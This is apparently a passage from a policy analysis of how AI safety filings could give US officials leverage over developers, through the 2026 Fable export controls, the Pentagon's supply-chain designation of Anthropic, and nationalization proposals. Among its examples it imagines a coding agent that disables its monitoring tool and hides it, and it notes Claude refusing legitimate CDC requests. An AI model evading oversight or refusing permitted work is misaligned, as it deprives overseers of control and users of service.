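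| Government testers at CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong | Anthropic | Commerce later lifted the controls, but that says nothing about the old safeguards |
| The government approved Fable's launch | A person close to Anthropic | Another company source said only that officials did not object |
| The jailbreak opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos | Administration officials | Anthropic denies it |
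| Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable | Sacks | A company source denies refusing a fix; Politico also reported that he resisted withdrawing the model |
| A group linked to China had already used the jailbreak | US officials, according to Semafor | Semafor could not establish their evidence; Anthropic says officials never raised it |

Anthropic has the better case on the narrow question of what Amazon's researchers obtained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. But the administration's worry was probably broader. One official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level of ability. If a simple technique could defeat one safeguard, officials could reasonably wonder whether a better technique would give users access to the model's restricted abilities.

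That worry justified asking for a fix, but the order was a poor way to get one. Americans could use the jailbreak as easily as foreigners. The order also restricted Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on employees can affect people who might be needed to repair the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

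### What Anthropic promised

On June 26 the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to customers worldwide the next day.

His letter recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that the department also "reserves the right" to reconsider if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

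Anthropic announced four commitments of its own on the same day. It described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals without marking which was which, but its descriptions allow a partial sorting:

- **Early access.** Government partners will get "expanded" access before release to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic staff will work beside the government's testers. The company had been doing pre-release tests with the government for nearly two years, so the new part is the extra access and probably the dedicated staff.
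- **Information about jailbreaks and misuse.** Anthropic will notify officials of significant cases, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat intelligence reports before publication. It will also join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under the June 2 order. Joining the clearinghouse is clearly new. Anthropic does not say how much of the rest it already did.
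- **Joint research.** The company will create teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing. It already did some joint work, but it presents the teams and the scale as new.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with officials and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation. The related plan for scoring jailbreaks is new and came out of the dispute. It would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it.

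The government came out of the dispute with more early access and more information than it had before. It is less clear how much of this Anthropic conceded under pressure. The company had spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the June order, and earlier that month Amodei had called for a government power to block unsafe models, so Anthropic may already have been willing to make some of the commitments. The timing suggests that the shutdown at least made them larger or brought them forward, since Anthropic could not sell Fable until the department was satisfied.

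### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI agreed to a restriction on its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch and without an export order. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

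OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26. According to MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), the company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand and had told officials which partners were taking part. OpenAI complied but objected to the process. In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, it said this kind of government control over access should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

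OpenAI scheduled the general release for July 9. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House had cleared the release after technical tests and talks with the company. According to Axios, however, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. Lutnick, by contrast, had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

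The distinction matters because the June order rules out mandatory licensing. If officials only make requests, OpenAI has no formal decision to appeal and the government takes no responsibility for the delay. But OpenAI made its choice within two weeks of seeing what had happened to Fable. Kessler later told Congress that companies that did not follow the voluntary route now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. A person familiar with the Fable dispute told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime."

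### Whether confidential information made the difference

In the case of the jailbreak, officials would almost certainly have got their way without any confidential information from Anthropic. Amazon found the jailbreak in a model that was already on the market and told officials about it, which it could have done even if Anthropic had never sent the government any documents. Officials then won by cutting off Anthropic's product. They did not need to threaten to reveal anything, and by the evening of June 12 they had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

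Officials tested the model before launch, which was the clearest form of privileged access in this case. The tests did not lead them to object, but might have influenced the later decision to restrict the model. Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, which he did not describe. He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. If the evaluation drew on results from early access, confidential information played a larger part than the public accounts suggest, though that would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI thought highly of the safeguards.

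Anthropic's list of Mythos users is better evidence of a confidential disclosure that backfired. Anthropic told officials who had access, and the Post reported that this damaged their trust in the company before the NSA pushed for export controls. The disclosure might also explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable's safeguards would be little reason to take a less protected model away from a small group of vetted organisations, but doubts about how Anthropic vetted them would be a stronger one. However, the Post relied on anonymous sources, and the government's formal demand did not mention the telecommunications firm, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*. Officials might also have learned of the firm's access some other way.

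The GPT-5.6 case comes closer to leverage from a filing, because OpenAI showed officials what the unreleased model could do and the officials then asked OpenAI to hold it back. But they may have asked because of GPT-5.6's general reputation or because they had no testing framework ready, and OpenAI may have agreed because the government had restricted Fable.

The Fable case shows that a single safety finding can give officials a reason to use a drastic power, and that a company may give way before anyone has tested the finding or the law. It doesn't show that officials would treat a company's own incident report the same way. Anthropic was also on worse terms with the administration than its rivals were, so its treatment is a poor guide to how officials would treat them. Under the June 30 terms, Anthropic must now tell the government about malicious use of its models, and the Commerce Department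 can restore the licence requirement if circumstances change. If the department did so because of something only Anthropic had reported, that would show more clearly that a company's own disclosure can give officials grounds to restrict it.

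## Could safety filings support security designations or harsher procurement terms?

A supply-chain-risk designation is an official finding that buying from a company would endanger government systems. It lets an agency exclude the company from contracts and stop other contractors from supplying its products. In March 2026, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received this designation before.

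The Pentagon's published reasons for the designation did not rely on a safety filing. But in September a federal appeals court upheld it under one of two statutes, partly on thin evidence about how Anthropic's model had behaved. A safety filing could contain much stronger evidence of that kind.

### The two statutes

The Pentagon used two statutes at once, Section 3252 of Title 10 and Section 4713 of Title 41. Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Section 3252's requirements in detail. Section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a wider range of threats, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW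 Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) describes Section 4713's separate route to court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of War | Executive agencies |
| Risk the government must find | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
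| Alternatives | Less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Less intrusive measures are not reasonably available |
| Notice | To committees of Congress; the statute gives the company no hearing beforehand, though the Constitution may | To the company, with a chance to respond before exclusion |
| Review | A lawsuit in a federal district court | A petition to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days of notice |

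### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

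In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

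Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the Pentagon's partners. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received letters on March 4, the same day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides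 were "very close" to a deal. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says that it did not receive the Section 4713 determination itself until March 19.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

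Judge Lin also held that the designation did not meet the requirements of Section 3252. The statute covers covert sabotage by an adversary, but Anthropic had openly disagreed about a contract. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic.

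The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under Section 4713. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and was reluctant to manage the military's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 a panel upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

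The majority did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252. It held that "any person" in Section 4713 includes a supplier with no hostile intent, and that the Pentagon's failure to give the required notice was harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Section 4713 also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

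Anthropic therefore remains excluded under only one statute. Judge Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the Section 3252 designation and the related orders to agencies, but the Pentagon can use its Section 4713 order to make contractors remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

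The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, while the request was pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

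### Whether confidential safety information played a part

The government filed its entire record in the California case on the public docket, so outsiders can check its reasons more fully than usual. Michael's memo cited the contract limits, Anthropic's statements to the press, an alleged demand for a role in approving operations, and an occasion when someone at Anthropic questioned a military use of Claude. It did not cite a safety filing. The record contains no supply-chain concern about Anthropic from before Hegseth's ultimatum, and Hegseth announced his conclusion before Michael wrote the memo.

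Judge Lin attributed the designation to Anthropic's public criticism, and the D.C. Circuit attributed it to Anthropic's refusal of the contract clause. Neither court traced it to a safety disclosure. Under the counterfactual test, the threat would have been just as strong without any confidential filing. The threat also failed to make Anthropic accept the clause.

Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from the government's power to designate it, and relatively little from the government's purchasing power. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the prospect of losing the contract had not changed his mind. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic estimated that the designation and the wider bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

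Private knowledge that the government had gained as a customer did help it later in court. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit relied on two episodes: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation. Judge Lin gave similar evidence little weight. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation that an Anthropic executive had asked about.

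The D.C. Circuit thus upheld a designation partly because of facts that had probably not prompted it. Officials could similarly use a safety filing to defend in court a decision they had made for other reasons.

### How a filing could strengthen a designation

Suppose a developer tells a government that one of its coding agents switched off a monitoring tool during internal use and hid what it had done. The developer retrains the model and reports the fix. Months later, the Pentagon asks the developer to drop a contractual limit on surveillance, and the developer refuses.

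The Pentagon would first need to get the report. California may pass incident reports to the federal government. The Pentagon could also discover the fault itself, because it includes the National Security Agency, which decides which models the June order covers. The same department can therefore test a model, negotiate to buy it and designate its developer.

Officials could then use the report to fill the largest gap in the Anthropic record. In his memo, Michael warned of "backdoors" without explaining how one would work, and the government later abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. Judge Lin found that the government's remaining concern, a tampered update, applied to many technology suppliers, and that only the government's lack of trust was specific to Anthropic. In the hypothetical case, the developer itself has described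 a concealed failure of control, and officials could say that its rivals had reported nothing similar.

A written admission that a model had defeated its monitoring would probably be enough to support a designation under Section 4713. The D.C. Circuit found Claude "subject to manipulation" because Anthropic trained it and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court asked only whether the Secretary's judgment was reasonable. Such an admission is better evidence than a few refusals that the company had already dealt with.

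Section 3252 would be harder to satisfy, because a misbehaving coding agent does not make its developer an adversary. But if the developer had reported that foreign hackers altered its model's weights, the hackers would be the adversary, and the Pentagon could argue that they might subvert military systems through the model. The developer could then lose its contracts after reporting a crime against it.

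The filing could also help the government meet the other requirements. The Pentagon tests each Claude model before using it, and Michael did not explain in his memo why those tests were inadequate. If the developer admitted in its report that ordinary tests had missed the fault, officials could cite this as a reason milder measures would not work. A very recent incident might also justify acting without warning, whereas Judge Lin found no urgency in Anthropic's case. A report written months before a dispute would also look less like an excuse than a memo written one business day after the decision. This matters in a retaliation case, where the government has to show that it would have taken the same action anyway.

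The developer might not find out in time that officials were relying on its own report. Section 3252 lets officials limit what they disclose, and Anthropic learned the basis for its designation only after it sued. A company in that position could not point out that it had already fixed the fault it reported.

Information about safeguards could also be used against a company. The D.C. Circuit's reading extends the 2018 Act to domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Officials could therefore cite a filing that recorded how often a model's safeguards block harmless requests as evidence that the model might fail in combat. Opponents have already used Anthropic's safety warnings against it. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier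 AI when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

A filing could also protect a company, because good technical information makes a weak accusation harder to sustain, provided the company or a court can see it. Judge Lin concluded that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had asked. The Pentagon also audited the Anthropic technology it already had, and the government did not claim in court that the audit had found anything malicious.

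### Contract terms, exclusivity and priority access

A designation requires formal findings, but the Pentagon needs much less to decline a contract, because the law gives it broad freedom to choose its suppliers. Officials who know what an unreleased model can do could use that knowledge in ordinary negotiations.

Suppose an agency has tested the next models of three developers. If it learns that a rival will soon match its current supplier, it can wait until then to demand looser usage limits and threaten to switch. Hegseth made a cruder version of this threat in February, when he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Anthropic had to judge for itself how good the alternatives were. An agency that had tested them all would know, and could bluff if they were poor. If the tests also revealed a weakness in the supplier's model, the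 agency could use it to demand a lower price or stricter guarantees.

Early knowledge would also help an agency that wanted exclusive or priority access to a model. If its testers found that a model was exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks, the agency could ask for several months of exclusive use before the developer knew what other customers would pay. It could instead ask for priority access, such as a guaranteed share of the developer's computing capacity during the launch, when capacity is scarcest. The June order already gives the government a head start over other trusted partners, and a developer that needed official goodwill to launch on time would find it hard to refuse requests for more.

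Such knowledge can also strengthen the seller's position, because officials who learn how good a model is have more reason to want it. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access. By mid-April, while the dispute was still in court, the White House was discussing ways to collaborate on Mythos, and, according to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

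### When a buyer may properly use safety information

A government that buys AI for military use needs to know how the AI fails. An agency would be negligent if it bought a model after receiving a report that the model had sabotaged its own monitoring. After such a report, the agency may reasonably demand repairs, run more tests, restrict the model to low-risk work or choose another supplier. Even Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to select the AI vendor it wants.

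Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Two of the appeals judges had a related worry. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These concerns are a good reason to keep Claude out of some weapons systems, but they do not justify forbidding a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated commercial work. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that ban.

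Pollack's distinction between law enforcement and a shakedown also suggests a test for government buyers. By that test, a security designation or harsher term is a shakedown if the company can end it only by giving up an unrelated contract term, rather than by fixing the reported fault.

For Anthropic, this test gives a different result for each of the government's two explanations. If the danger was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have reduced its ability to do so, yet Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted those terms. If the danger was that Anthropic might object to a lawful operation while it was under way, the demand was at least related to the risk. Removing the contract limits would have addressed part of that risk, but it would not have removed any refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model.

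The timing and scope of a measure also help show its purpose. An agency with a real safety concern will normally record the concern before choosing a punishment, let the company respond, limit the measure to the systems at risk, and treat other suppliers with the same fault the same way. Some cases will still be difficult because officials can have both a sound safety reason and a bad motive. A court would then have to decide whether the officials would have taken the same measure against a supplier that had reported an identical fault but accepted every contract term.

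## Could safety filings be used to press for nationalization?

A supply-chain designation shuts a company out of government work, whereas nationalization would put it under government ownership. Senators, administration officials, company executives and commentators discussed versions of nationalization in 2026, and one Senate bill would have the agency that collects safety data also plan for nationalization. Confidential filings could help officials justify a compulsory order or make a threat more believable, but they would not give a president the power to take over a company. Congress would nearly always have to grant that power.

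### Forms of state control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), policy analyst Adam Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalization. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, also counts dependence on state contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes as nationalization, and concludes that it has already begun in AI. By that standard, most large defence contractors are partly nationalized. These forms differ considerably in what they give the government and in what US law requires for each.

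| Form | What the government gets | What US law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Full public ownership | The company's shares or assets, and control of them | In practice an act of Congress, and compensation for the owners |
| Equity stake | Part of the profits, perhaps with votes or board seats | The company's consent and legal authority to acquire the shares, or a statute that compels the transfer |
| Golden share | A veto over certain decisions | The company's agreement, usually in return for an approval it needs |
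| Compulsory order | First call on what the company produces | A finding under the Defense Production Act that the order serves national defence, and payment |
| Dependence on state contracts | Influence, because the company fears losing the business | Ordinary purchasing law |

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts usually set this at the market price. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* puts OpenAI's mid-2026 valuation at $852 billion. Half the company would have cost $426 billion at that price, which only Congress could have provided.

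Even in an emergency, a president needs authority from Congress to take over a company. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. Some older mobilisation laws still let a president take over a plant, with fair compensation, if its owner refuses certain military orders. But Congress wrote those laws with factories and mines in mind, and it is doubtful that they cover a company that supplies a model over the internet.

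Congress could try to avoid paying for a stake in AI companies by using a tax. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026, based on a proposal by legal writers at LPE Project to give the public part-ownership of the largest AI firms and a say in how they are run. The bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). The companies would probably argue in court that so large a tax on so few firms amounts to a taking.

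The Trump administration has acquired smaller stakes by agreement. In August 2025 it took nearly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, without board seats, by converting CHIPS Act subsidies into stock (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). It also got a golden share in U.S. Steel when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the firm, which lets it veto plant closures and other major decisions. Intel wanted a subsidy and U.S. Steel wanted approval of a foreign takeover. A frontier developer that needs neither can more easily refuse to give the government a stake.

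### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the president direct scarce materials and services and pay for more production. Congress has since extended the law to cover natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". In October 2026 Trump announced he would use it to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

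The Act no longer allows the government to take ownership, because Congress let its original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its rules also let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or if the order is for something the company doesn't supply. A developer could argue that its usage limits are regular terms and that a model retrained without safeguards is a product it has never sold, but it is unclear whether either argument would succeed.

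Even so, an order could give officials much of what they might want from ownership. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February to use the Act against Anthropic, Fortune's AI editor speculated that doing so would have been "a sort of soft nationalization" of the company's production, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

A president can also use the Defense Production Act to require safety filings. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president who revived the requirement could collect the reports and issue compulsory orders under the same law.

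Contracts give the government less leverage. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* calls that sum "chump change" compared with the tens of billions that companies like OpenAI spend. Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so its two-year contract would have brought in at most about 0.2 percent of that each year.

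### Who has proposed it, and why

OpenAI made the most concrete offer of a stake. In early July 2026 it was in talks to give the federal government 5 percent of the company, worth nearly $43 billion. According to SAN, OpenAI made the offer before the government asked. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every major American developer to give the same share to a public fund modelled on Alaska's oil-wealth fund. Creating the fund would probably take an act of Congress, and no rival had said whether it would join. Altman first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, according to Thubron. Anthropic was reportedly not involved.

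Giving the US government a stake might gain OpenAI some protection. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, suggests that this could improve relations with the administration and prevent a public backlash. Kalash thinks a small stake could serve as "political insurance" that costs a company less than punitive regulation or an antitrust case. He warns that a government may become less willing to investigate a company it partly owns, and recommends that a separate fund with no political control hold the shares.

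The idea has divided Trump's side. Trump described it as "a partnership with the American public" and said that his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". His former AI czar, David Sacks, objected that direct government ownership and control could lead to a Chinese-style social credit system, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for handing the government stakes in companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

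The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news site Zeteo, that a few untrustworthy men control a weapon of mass destruction. He cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and another, Jacob Coxon, who quit because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives. Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic supports, under which regulators could block a model only if it risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful.

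A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), says that the owners should get nothing and that the Defense Production Act "can be the lever of victory". But the Act gives no power to confiscate a company, and even if Congress added one, the Constitution would still require compensation.

Thierer opposes both hard and soft nationalization. He thinks industries discover which technologies and business models work through competition, and that a government that part-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Neither he nor Ackerman relies on confidential information, and new filings would do little to settle a disagreement about who should own powerful technology.

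Company executives have discussed nationalization as a reaction to their industry's behaviour. Around the start of March 2026, soon after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic ran out, Alex Karp of the defence software company Palantir said that AI companies would bring nationalization on themselves if they took white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Around the same time, Altman said it "might be better" if the government built artificial general intelligence, but that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. He added that he had sensed a fear of nationalization behind many of the questions people were asking him.

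By September, Karp had a more cynical explanation. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to call for government intervention in order to shift their legal liabilities, for example over copyright, and secure their finances. Karp is not a neutral observer, since Palantir sells software to the same government, but his argument suggests that some companies might welcome a degree of state ownership.

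### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The most direct connection proposed between safety information and nationalization is in a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to provide, on request, "materials and information necessary to carry out the program". The bill's examples include the model's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. Nobody could release a model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

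The programme would run classified tests and give developers a formal report on the results. It would also have to prepare "proposed options for regulatory or governmental oversight, including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". These options would aim to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, which it would have to update every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

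The bill does not authorize nationalization, and Congress could ignore the options. But the department would have a lot of discretion over when to raise the alarm. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. A system also counts if someone could "easily" modify it to do these things. Outsiders would find it hard to challenge the department's judgment, because the tests behind it would be classified.

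The developer's materials would also be more useful in a takeover than any filing under current state law. The government could use the code and weights to run the model on its own computers, and the training data would help it build the next one. The bill sets no limit on what the department may do with these materials.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers and no new money, but calls the duty to provide information, backed by the fine, a "de facto regulatory scheme". The senators introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

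### What a secret filing would add

A filing might show that a model had crossed a dangerous capability threshold, but developers often announce this themselves. Thierer traces the latest calls for nationalization partly to Anthropic's public warning that Mythos was too powerful for immediate release. People who argue that AI is too dangerous to leave in private hands can therefore quote the companies' public statements.

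A secret filing would add most to the case for nationalization if it contradicted what the company was saying in public. For example, a developer might describe its released models as well controlled while telling the government that an unreleased model has repeatedly evaded monitoring. Officials would then have specific evidence of a present danger months before anyone else. A state incident report would probably be too brief to provide that evidence, but a detailed internal-use summary or the government's own tests might.

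To win public support for nationalization, officials would have to publish at least some of the evidence from the filings, and the company and independent experts could then dispute it. Officials could instead brief members of Congress in private, but those members would be voting on whether to spend hundreds of billions of dollars for reasons they couldn't explain to voters. Even a real and widely known emergency doesn't necessarily give a president the power to seize an industry, as the 1952 steel seizure case showed.

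Secret evidence would be more useful to support a compulsory order, which officials can issue without a vote in Congress if they find that it serves national defence. Courts are often reluctant to second-guess such findings. The government shut down Fable with a private letter a day after Amazon's chief executive told officials about the jailbreak. A filing describing a serious loss of control could similarly support an order giving the military first use of a model or the computing power behind it.

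Filings could also help officials plan a takeover. A developer could copy a model's weights abroad or delete them within hours, so officials would want to know where the weights were kept and who had access. Officials might learn this from reports on weight security, and internal-use summaries could show which unreleased model mattered most. New York's list of a private developer's larger owners would help anyone planning to buy or seize the shares. Staff are harder to secure, because the government could not force key researchers to work for it even if a filing identified them.

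Confidential safety information could also affect the price the government pays for shares. Suppose the government was buying 5 percent of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation, and had seen test results that would raise the valuation by 20 percent once investors learned of them. It would pay $42.6 billion for shares that would soon be worth $51.1 billion. A damaging incident report would lower the valuation, so a government that planned to buy or seize a company could save money by making the report public first. This doesn't apply to OpenAI's offer, because OpenAI proposed to give the shares away.

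### Whether the threat alone could win concessions

Officials might win concessions from a company just by mentioning nationalization. Suppose a company is worth $800 billion and its owners expect that nationalization would pay them 25 percent less than that, a loss of $200 billion. If they think refusing a government demand carries a 0.1 percent chance of nationalization, and a damaging filing raises that to 0.5 percent, their expected loss from refusing rises from $200 million to $1 billion. The filing gives the government up to $800 million of informational leverage, even though nationalization remains very unlikely.

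The probabilities in this example are invented, and no real company could estimate such small ones with any confidence. Its executives would have to judge how serious the threat was, and there are good reasons to discount it. The president can't nationalize the company without Congress, and he can't promise that Congress will leave the company alone if it concedes. If Sanders's bill were gaining support, a concession to the White House would do nothing to stop it. An official who wanted something from a developer would do better to threaten a compulsory order, because the president can both issue and withdraw one.

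Officials may not need to go as far as nationalization. Transformer reported that the White House slowed the spread of Mythos with a request, in what former Trump adviser Dean Ball called "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

A government that owned part of an AI company would have somewhat less incentive to threaten it with leaks, because it would share the losses. With a 5 percent stake, the government would bear $10 million of a $200 million loss, which would hardly deter it. Under Sanders's plan it would bear about half, so officials would have more reason to keep bad news quiet. The company would then have less to fear from its filings, but the public might be less informed about the danger.

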